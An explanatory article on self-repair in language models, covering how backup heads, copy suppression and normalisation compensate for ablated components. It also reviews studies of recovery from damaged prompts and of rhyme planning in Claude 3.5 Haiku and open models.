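# Self-repair in language models: built-in correction and learning from errors

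## How a model works and where a correction can take place

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats. Models make mistakes, and some of these are later corrected. Sometimes a later part of the network compensates for an earlier part that researchers have damaged. At other times the correction is visible in the text, as when an answer changes course halfway or a written chain of reasoning retracts a step. *Recovery* is the neutral word for any return to a correct or intended output after something went wrong.

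These recoveries look much alike from the outside. How much we can rely on them depends on what produced the correction and whether any of it remains when a similar problem comes up again. Judging either requires some understanding of how the network works.

### From text to the next token

A tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The network that processes them is a transformer, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains step by step. An embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the vectors (OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96). Finally, an unembedding turns the last vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. One run through the whole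 stack is called a *forward pass*.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of *attention heads*, which run in parallel and move information from one token position to another. The MLP consists of simple units called neurons, which process information within a single position. If a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the neurons at the last word can't use information from the word "Dallas" until an attention head has moved it there.

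Each layer reads a running sum of vectors at a position and adds its own output to it. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the *residual stream*. The final vector at a position is the original embedding plus everything that every head and every MLP has added. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading a piece of information and writing out its negative. An error that layer 10 adds may therefore not affect the output, because layer 30 can outweigh it. Layer 10 can't correct an error from layer 30, because it has finished by the time layer 30 runs and nothing travels back to earlier layers within a forward pass.

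A model's output feeds back into it only through the text. Once the software has picked a token, it appends that token and starts another forward pass on the longer text, so the model's own words become part of its input. (In practice the software stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them, but attention heads can still read from every earlier position.) Later forward passes can therefore respond to a mistake in the text, but they can also build on it.

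All these operations use the *weights*, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while a model is in use. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that a forward pass computes, and they differ from prompt to prompt.

### Features, and ways to interfere with them

Single neurons are poor units for explaining how a model works, since most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that tends to stand for a recognisable concept. The survey gives the example of three features represented by three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, reading along its own arrow gives the full value and reading along each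 of the other two gives minus half of it. A unit that turns negative numbers into zero removes that interference. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the result is the same as if none were, so the scheme relies on few features being active at once.

Researchers usually find features by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Finding a feature does not show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest, some decoder can read the information off the activations better than chance. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed mechanism. At the highest, the explanation predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A claim about a direction that is active on incorrect arithmetic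 would rank near the bottom of this scale until an experiment showed that switching the direction off prevents corrections.

*Ablation* is one way to run such an experiment, in which the researcher removes or overwrites a component's output and observes what changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on other text (resample ablation). The choice matters because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. An ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component, provided that nothing else in the model compensates for the loss.

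*Activation patching* is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, to test whether that activation causes the output. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher saves the activations for "The Louvre is in", runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten from the first run, and checks whether the output shifts from Rome towards Paris. Patching can show which activations carry the difference between two prompts, but it gives no information about what they have in common.

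The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give very different results. If either of two components can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, so neither appears to matter. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, which shows that both can do the job. A network with built-in backups has this structure, so the most obvious experiment, breaking one part at a time, tends to miss the parts that are best backed up.

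*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. It can show that the direction can change the output under the tested conditions, but not whether the model normally produces the behaviour that way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distinction with refusals. If changing an activation makes a model refuse more often, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal, but not yet that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal).

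### Attribution graphs and their limits

An attribution graph maps the steps between a prompt and one output token. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024.

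The researchers first train a stand-in for the model's MLPs to reproduce their outputs as closely as possible, using features that are mostly inactive. The stand-in for Haiku had 30 million features. They run a prompt, note which features are active, and compute how much each one adds to every later feature and to the output. Then they prune the result and group related features by hand. Pruning typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

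Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and from there, together with "say a capital" features, to "Austin". It also has a shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues also tested it on the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones made the model answer "Sacramento". The swap is strong evidence for an intermediate Texas step, though the shortcut ran in parallel with it.

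Such clean cases are a minority. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say that even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Some of the reasons lie in how the graphs are built. In the 18-layer model on which Ameisen and colleagues tested the method, the best stand-in agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. For each prompt, they correct the remaining differences with error nodes, which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. The corrected stand-in then matches the original's output exactly, but it may do so by a different mechanism. When they disturbed both networks in the same way, the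 effects were similar one layer later but increasingly different over further layers.

Other gaps matter more for studying corrections. The graphs copy attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. If a model revises a number because an attention head attended back to it, the graph shows that information came from that position, but not why the head attended there. The graphs also leave out inactive features unless a researcher adds them by hand, so a correction that works by suppressing something is easy to miss. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs. The graphs still contain error nodes, however. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four stand-in designs on two scores for how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes, where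 1 would mean all of it. The best design reached 0.617 on the stricter score and 0.902 on the other.

### Activations, text and weights

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 times 24. The answer is 408, the sum of 17 times 20 (340) and 17 times 4 (68). Suppose the model first gets 398 because it calculates the second product as 58 instead of 68. The correction to 408 can then be held in any of three places.

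A correction can take place entirely within the activations. For example, the residual stream favours 398 halfway through the layers, but later layers shift it towards 408, and the model writes 408. A reader can't tell from the answer that the model corrected anything.

A correction can also be in the text. The model writes 398, and a line later it writes that 17 times 4 is 68, not 58, so the result is 408. Both numbers are now in the context, the text that the model can read, and every later forward pass in the conversation has access to them. If the user next asks for double the result, the model can use 408, but it can also use 398. A new conversation starts without either number, since models are natively stateless, as *AI Meets Brain* (2025) puts it. Software can store the text and put it back into the context later, and then the correction lasts as long as someone keeps the note and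 the software retrieves it.

The third place a correction can happen is in the weights. A developer adds the problem the model got wrong to a training set and trains the model until it answers 408. The model then gives 408 even in a new conversation with no notes, but it may still get 17 times 26 wrong.

Research on memory in language models uses similar categories. *MemOS* (2025) distinguishes plaintext, activation and parameter memory. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) adds that activations and caches usually last for one session, while edits to the weights can persist across sessions and change later behaviour. The categories overlap somewhat, because text affects a model only once a forward pass has turned it into activations. Unlike the other kinds, though, text can be read by people, saved and given to a different model.

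The weights last the longest of the three, but a correction may not always belong there. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026), Niu, Zhao and colleagues gave four small models (the largest with 8 billion weights) 50 examples of facts or rules about invented words, so that earlier training could not help. In one condition, they kept the examples in the context and the weights fixed. In another, they updated all the weights on the examples for 2 or 20 steps, then removed the examples. All four models recalled the facts perfectly when the examples were in context, but none got above 5% when the facts were only in the weights. Recall was still 4.67% after 200 steps on the one model for which the paper reports a run of that length.

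Results differed on a task where the model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract according to a rule it could only infer from examples. The smallest Qwen model tested got 26% right with the examples in context, 41% after two training steps on the examples instead, and 64% with both. The tasks were made up and the training recipe was simple, so the results are weak evidence of what a careful weight edit can store. They do show that a brief update on a correct fact can leave the model unable to produce that fact. Niu and colleagues also reset the weights before every new instance, and a change in the weights lasts only if someone keeps the changed copy.

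### Two things called self-repair

In ordinary English "self-repair" would cover both the silent version of the 408 example and the one in which the model takes back its words. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, use it only for silent compensation inside the forward pass for a damaged or missing component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give it a number. They begin with a head's *direct effect* (DE), the amount by which the head's own output raises the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside anything that later components make of it. They then overwrite the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and compare the change in the logit with the change in the direct effect:

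self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and nothing else changes, overwriting the head should lower the logit by about 0.5. If the logit drops by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the amount the rest of the network compensated for. The network doesn't need to detect a fault for this to happen. Rushing and Nanda trace part of the effect to a normalisation step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size. Removing a contribution usually shrinks the stream, so the stream is divided by a smaller number and the remaining contributions have a larger effect.

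*Self-correction* is a revision, visible in the text, of something the model itself has written. It is *intrinsic* if the model gets no outside information about whether its first answer was right. *Backtracking* is when a model abandons a line of reasoning partway and resumes from an earlier point. Self-correction differs from self-repair, in which the network compensates for damage, usually introduced by a researcher, before the next token appears. In self-correction, the model revises errors in its own text, which takes further forward passes. The two abilities have to be measured separately, because a network could compensate for the loss of nearly any attention head and still never correct a wrong sum.

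### Four questions about any recovery

Whether an output counts as an error depends on the standard used. In the 398 example, the standard is arithmetic. In an ablation experiment, the model has made no mistake; a researcher has disabled part of it, and "correct" means whatever the intact model would have written. When a model starts to comply with a harmful request and then refuses, the developer sets the standard, and the user who made the request may well think the refusal is the error.

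*Would the change have happened without the error?* A model that writes "wait, let me check" after right and wrong sums alike is checking out of habit, though it will sometimes catch a mistake. Whether an error caused a particular check is a counterfactual question, and Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They rank evidence on three levels, with correlations at the bottom, interventions in the middle and counterfactuals at the top, and evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. For visible text, a researcher can use an intervention as a substitute by changing the wrong sum 398 to the correct 408 in the transcript, letting the model continue many times from both versions, and counting how often it stops to check. If it checks clearly more often after 398, that is middle-level evidence that wrong sums make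 checking more likely on average, but it does not prove that 398 caused the check in any single run.

When a model recovers from an error, it is useful to establish whether the error changed its activations, its text or its weights. A recovery may use more than one of these. A visible correction always involves activations as well as text. The model presumably learned the habit of checking during training, so that habit was in its weights long before this particular sum.

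A model, or the system around it, *learns from an error* only when the error changes how it handles later cases and that change outlasts the correction of the error. Whether a saved note counts as much as a change in the weights is open to argument, as is whether a mechanism that never changes can be said to correct itself. Suppose a model gets 17 times 24 wrong, then corrects its answer to 408. Asking the same question again in the same conversation is a weak test of learning, since the model can copy 408 from the earlier text. A better test asks for 17 times 26 in a new conversation and compares the answer with that of an otherwise identical model that never made the first mistake.

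## Removed attention heads and damaged prompts

Silent compensation is easiest to study in a task where researchers already know which attention heads the model uses. One such task is name completion in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

### Backup heads and negative heads

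*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how the model arrives at the name. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to keep later heads from attending to "John". Three *name-mover heads* near the end of the network then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

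The researchers also ablated the name movers by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name should come next but removes which name it should be. Other heads, which normally do little in this task, then began to copy the right name. Wang and colleagues called them *backup name movers*.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured this handover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using the margin between the logit of the right name and the logit of the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

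Some of the compensation comes from heads that were lowering the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found two of these *negative heads*, which lower the logit of "Mary". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained this behavior in *Copy Suppression* by studying one of the two heads on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the context, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. By their measure, this *copy suppression* accounts for 76.9% of what the head does.

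In the name task, the same head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers are copying that name from earlier in the sentence. When a researcher removes the name movers, there is less copying to suppress, so the head pushes "Mary" down less, which partly offsets the loss of the name movers' upward push. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after the removal, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

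The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. Researchers only partly know what the heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Most backup heads hardly changed, so something else in that output must be suppressing them.

### How much of the damage disappears

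If a head's direct effect falls by 1.0 but the logit falls by only 0.3, the self-repair formula gives 0.7. If the logit had risen by 0.2 instead, the self-repair would be 1.2, which is more than the head contributed. If the logit had fallen by 1.4, the result would be −0.4. Rushing and Nanda treat a negative value as breakage, since later components did worse without the head.

The formula doesn't show where the 0.7 came from. A backup head may have added 0.7, or a negative head that had been subtracting 0.7 may have stopped.

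In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of response in a larger model, a 7-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They removed one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, also lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

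The response also grew with the size of the loss. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. But at that depth, nearly all of the response came from MLPs suppressing less, and very little came from other attention layers contributing more.

Ablation is damage that a model never undergoes in normal use, so the ability to survive it seems like a waste of weights. Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network to keep it from relying too heavily on any of them. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary by finding backups in Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind trained without it. They conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would make spare capacity useful.

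Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and measured the effect on ordinary text. They used a million tokens for Pythia-1B, an openly available model, and repeated the test on other models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely. For a single head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole direct effect on another, in which case the model predicted better without the head. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to how much removing the head changed the logit. The 70% from Chinchilla is therefore an average for one kind of prompt and one kind of damage, and can't be used to predict how well the model will perform on the next prompt.

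### Normalisation and anti-erasure

Part of the repair comes from normalisation (LayerNorm), which divides the residual stream by its own size. This part doesn't require any head or neuron to change its output. For example, in a stream of only two numbers, (3, 4), one head might write the 3 and another the 4. The stream's length is 5, so normalisation gives (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher removes the head that wrote the 3, the stream becomes (0, 4), its length is 4, and normalisation gives (0, 1). The other head's contribution rises from 0.8 to 1.0, even though it still writes 4.

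If the logit of the correct token is the sum of the two numbers, it falls from 1.4 to 1.0, a loss of 0.4. The removed head had a direct effect of 0.6, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.2, all of it from the division.

This also happens in real models. Rushing and Nanda removed a head from the last layer of Pythia-160M and measured the normalisation divisor on the tokens where that head had mattered most. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. No other head or MLP comes after the heads in this model's last layer, so any repair of their direct effect must come from normalisation. Replacing a helpful head's output with zeros sometimes even raised the logit of the correct token.

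Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% because the raw fractions were often extreme, and they say the figure is evidence that this compensation exists rather than a measure of its size.

Another part of the repair comes from MLP neurons that work like the negative heads. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron that depends on the head's output subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula again gives a self-repair of 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure* because the neuron had been erasing part of what the head wrote.

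A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head from Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons respond depends on the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

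McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate erasure from a true backup. An input u sets a component x so that x = u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is whatever a later component adds. In erasure, f = −x cancels x, so the output is 0 whether or not x is removed. In a backup, f is 0 when x = u and becomes u otherwise, so the output is u with or without x. Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only the backup depends on whether x equals u. The backup also needs its own access to u, which the backup heads in GPT-2 Small have because "Mary" is still in the sentence for them to copy.

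### Why a network might have backups

Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible explanation called the *iterative inference* hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream is an estimate of the final output, and that each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads in different layers may then be able to do the same job. The earliest head to receive the cue does it, and probably also writes a signal that the job is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. If a researcher removes the early head, the cue is still there when the later heads run.

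Some of their experiments fit this account. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names as well. They also found heads that repress themselves. In GPT-2 Medium, they added three times one head's output to the stream that the same head reads. The head's direct effect shrank, as we would expect if its output included a signal that the work was done.

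The hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda noticed no self-repair for heads that look up the previous token or for induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, though they call this anecdotal. The name task also relies on a chain of specialised heads, and the heads that block attention to "John" have no obvious substitutes in other layers.

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally. The normalisation result made them more cautious. An ablation can put the network into a state that no text would produce, and they suspect that many other cases of self-repair could be side effects of this.

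### Finding backups, and what single ablations miss

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if researchers measure each head separately in the intact model. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures every candidate head twice. They remove the candidate from the intact model and record how much the output changes. Then they remove the name movers, remove the candidate as well, and record how much further the output changes. The score is the growth from one measurement to the other:

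score = (effect of removing the candidate once the name movers are gone) − (effect of removing it while they are present)

A head scores near zero if it has little effect in either condition or the same effect in both. A backup head scores high because it has an effect only after the name movers are removed.

They tested whether this score ranks the eight known backups above the other heads. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that looks only at the intact model. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers reached 0.758, which is lower than conditional co-ablation because it also picks up heads that were already important before the removal.

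To test whether the result was a general reaction to damage, Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much harm at a similar depth. The AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. When they held the normalisation divisor at its original value, the AUC rose to 0.983. The backups in GPT-2 Small therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads, and normalisation doesn't cause the effect.

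To test whether the backups were responsible for the repair, they removed the name movers and froze the known backups at their original outputs. Freezing the backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57. This was only about half the drop expected from the 1.11 growth in the backups' direct contribution, possibly because other components made up for part of the loss.

The evidence outside the name task is weaker. Across four kinds of heads, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads that the method selected explained more of the model's behaviour than randomly chosen heads did. They explained more than the model's next-strongest induction heads, a more demanding comparison, in only five of the eight. The method also requires researchers to know which heads to remove first.

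Removing the three name movers lowers the margin by 11%, so someone who looked only at the margin could easily conclude that these heads hardly matter. Rushing and Nanda think this problem is manageable in studies that only sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when the network makes up for part of their loss. Borderline components can still end up in the wrong group. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros as replacement values or holding normalisation fixed. Neither would reveal a dormant backup, because finding one requires removing heads together.

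### Damage in the prompt

Ablations damage the network, but in ordinary use the damage is more likely to be in the prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied when a model still answers correctly despite missing, replaced or misspelt words, and what happens inside the model when it does.

Garg and Beck began with two small transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. They trained them from scratch on error-free number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52, 56, in which the step grows by one each time. At test time, they replaced some of the numbers and checked whether the model still predicted the right next number. The larger model, which has 10 layers, was right 95% of the time when 10% of the numbers were set to zero, 67% when 30% were, and 23% when 50% were.

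So the model could tolerate some damage that did not appear in its training text. However, Garg and Beck trained it with dropout, which exposed it to some internal damage. The sequences are also so redundant that a reader can work out the rule from a few intact neighbours.

Garg and Beck used activation patching to follow the effect of the damage through the layers. They ran the damaged sequence and copied in activations from the intact one, separately at the damaged and undamaged positions. At the first layer of the larger model, patching a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged position. By the fourth or fifth layer the pattern had reversed, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. They found the same shift from damaged to undamaged positions in five pretrained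 language models with 1 to 32 billion weights, though at different depths.

I would expect much of this pattern in any transformer.

At the first layer, the two runs differ mainly at the damaged positions, so patching other positions changes little. At the last layer, only the final position can affect the prediction. The two phases show where the information travels, but they aren't evidence that any step is a repair.

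Garg and Beck also disabled up to all eight heads in one layer of the larger model by making them attend evenly to everything. Averaged over the layers, this hardly changed accuracy, which was 65% instead of 67% with 30% of the numbers zeroed. They conclude that the recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. But they disabled heads in only one layer at a time, so the result can't rule out that heads in different layers back each other up.

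The pretrained models answered questions about science, common sense and short passages. One question was which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands. With half of the question replaced by filler words, it began "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them", but the four answer choices, including the correct "dry palms", stayed intact. A model that answered correctly may have recovered the question, but it may also have picked the most likely choice or guessed. Garg and Beck acknowledge that knowledge from training may contribute to these models' performance.

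They then tested whether failures can be predicted before the model writes anything. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on first-layer activations at the end of the damaged prompt. The probe predicted failures with an average AUC of 0.78. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts would catch 16% to 33% of all failures, depending on the model, and 58% to 77% of the flagged prompts would fail. This could help a system decide when to ask the user for a cleaner prompt. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the test pooled lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the probe may partly be measuring the amount of damage.

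### Repair added by training

Garg and Beck then fine-tuned the 10-layer model on damaged sequences, with the intact sequences as the correct answers. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were damaged. After fine-tuning on sequences with half of the numbers zeroed, its accuracy did not fall to 50% until 90% of the numbers were damaged. Accuracy on intact sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Fine-tuning on more heavily damaged sequences worked less well, and with 90% of the numbers zeroed, accuracy on intact sequences fell to 60%.

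The original tolerance was a by-product of learning to continue intact sequences. The model gained the additional tolerance from its errors during fine-tuning, when the training procedure compared its wrong predictions on damaged sequences with the right numbers and adjusted the weights. That change lasts and applies to sequences the model hasn't seen before. Once fine-tuning ends, the weights are fixed, so failing on one damaged prompt doesn't help the model with the next.

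The jump from 40% to 90% applies only to this small model and its number sequences. When Garg and Beck fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on damaged questions, it generally became more robust, most clearly on questions about a passage. The gains on science and common-sense questions were smaller, and no single level of damage in training was best for everything.

### Detecting an error or tolerating damage

Most of these mechanisms work without detecting an error. Normalisation boosts the remaining contributions whether the missing one was right or wrong. Copy suppression responds to copying, whether or not the copied word is correct. It lowers the model's score for the wrong word "love" after "All's fair in love and", but also for the right word "Mary" in the name task. Copy suppression still improves the model's predictions overall.

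Backup heads are the best candidates for detection because they become active when the usual heads fail. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports tests of what they respond to. As ten heads that retrieve information from the context were removed one after another from Pythia-410M, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. A further test left those heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. Copy suppression still weakened, but the backup heads did not become active, so they aren't simply responding to the loss of that direct input.

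*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes compensation as a "standing coefficient" already present in the intact model, and not as a reaction to damage at all. It treats an ablation as a dose, meaning an amount by which the researcher turns a component down. In the earlier example, the neuron subtracts 0.7 for every 1.0 that the head adds. If the head adds only 0.5, the neuron subtracts 0.35, whether a researcher turned the head down or the prompt activated it less. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew gradually as they removed more of the name movers, which is compatible with this view. They also found that the backups respond to particular heads, but this fits either view, because a fixed relationship can be just as specific.

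Damaged prompts give the clearest sign that a model has information about a fault. In the pretrained models, Garg and Beck could tell from the activations whether a prompt was damaged, with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00 from the early layers onwards. They did not test whether recovery gets worse without that information, so the model may not use it. Even if it does, the correction is not visible in the answer, whereas a model recovering from steering may visibly return to the question.

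The number sequences could provide a more direct test. A person who reads 46, 47, 49, 52, 56, 16 can see that the last number should be 61 and continue with 67. Garg and Beck always left the last number intact, so their results don't show whether the model could do the same.

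## A rhyme plan that researchers replace

Garg and Beck damaged the prompt, so a model could find signs of the damage in its input. Researchers can also leave the prompt intact and change what the model is preparing to write. The best-known experiment of this kind uses a rhyming couplet.

### The couplet experiment

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", a line that has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after it. The researchers expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that it did not plan ahead.

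The attribution graph for "rabbit" suggested that the model planned the rhyme in advance. Some of the graph's most important features were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit", and these influenced the choice of the last word several tokens later.

To test this in the model, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The line then ended in "habit", and *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the ending also changed. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which produced the word "like". The new line doesn't need a comparison to end in "habit", and it doesn't contain one.

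Lindsey and colleagues steered the model away from "rabbit" and "habit" and towards "green" at one token position at a time. The ending changed only when they steered at the line break.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines suit a moonlit scene, but neither rhymes with "light". One line published as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word. The published samples are all successes, so they don't show whether the model returned to a proper rhyme in the other 30%.

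Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied. In the other poems, the stand-in network may have lacked features for the planned word, or Haiku may not have planned one. The experiment shows that Haiku can write towards a chosen word, but not how often it does so.

### The line break in other models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes whether information about the rhyme is present at the line break from whether the model uses it there.

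To test whether a rhyme plan was present, researchers trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at different positions in the text. They used Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of various sizes. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break were clearly more accurate than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, which has 27 billion weights.

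The researchers used activation patching to test whether models use the rhyme information present at the line break. They took a first line ending in "fright", replaced the activation at the line break with one from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how many second lines now rhymed with "fear". The patch had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where 63% of second lines switched to the new rhyme at the best layer. The test used just five pairs of prompts, so the 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. In all the other models, including a Llama with 70 billion weights, patching the line break had almost no effect, which indicates that they didn't use the rhyme information there. Patching the last word of the first line usually did change the rhyme in these models.

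Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching the heads one at a time had no effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching all five, using only the information that came from the rhyme word, switched the rhyme in 57% of the lines, which is 90% of the effect of overwriting the whole activation. A search that tested only single heads would have missed this mechanism, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

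Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using ten groups of rhyming words. For each pair of groups they computed a steering vector:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the original rhyme)

They added this vector at a single token and let the model write the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering on the last word of the first line worked in all the models, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Steering at the line break had a large effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

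The two studies therefore agree about where steering works but draw different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" present in models with 1 billion weights or more. Ma and Rui say that the models other than Gemma-3-27B rely on the rhyme word throughout. Ma and Rui's reading is safer for results at the last word, because changing the activation there is close to changing the word itself. That change would also redirect a model that doesn't plan and looks back for the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

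Even in Gemma3 27B, later tokens can get the rhyme from the line's last word as well as from the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked only one, and failed only when they blocked both.

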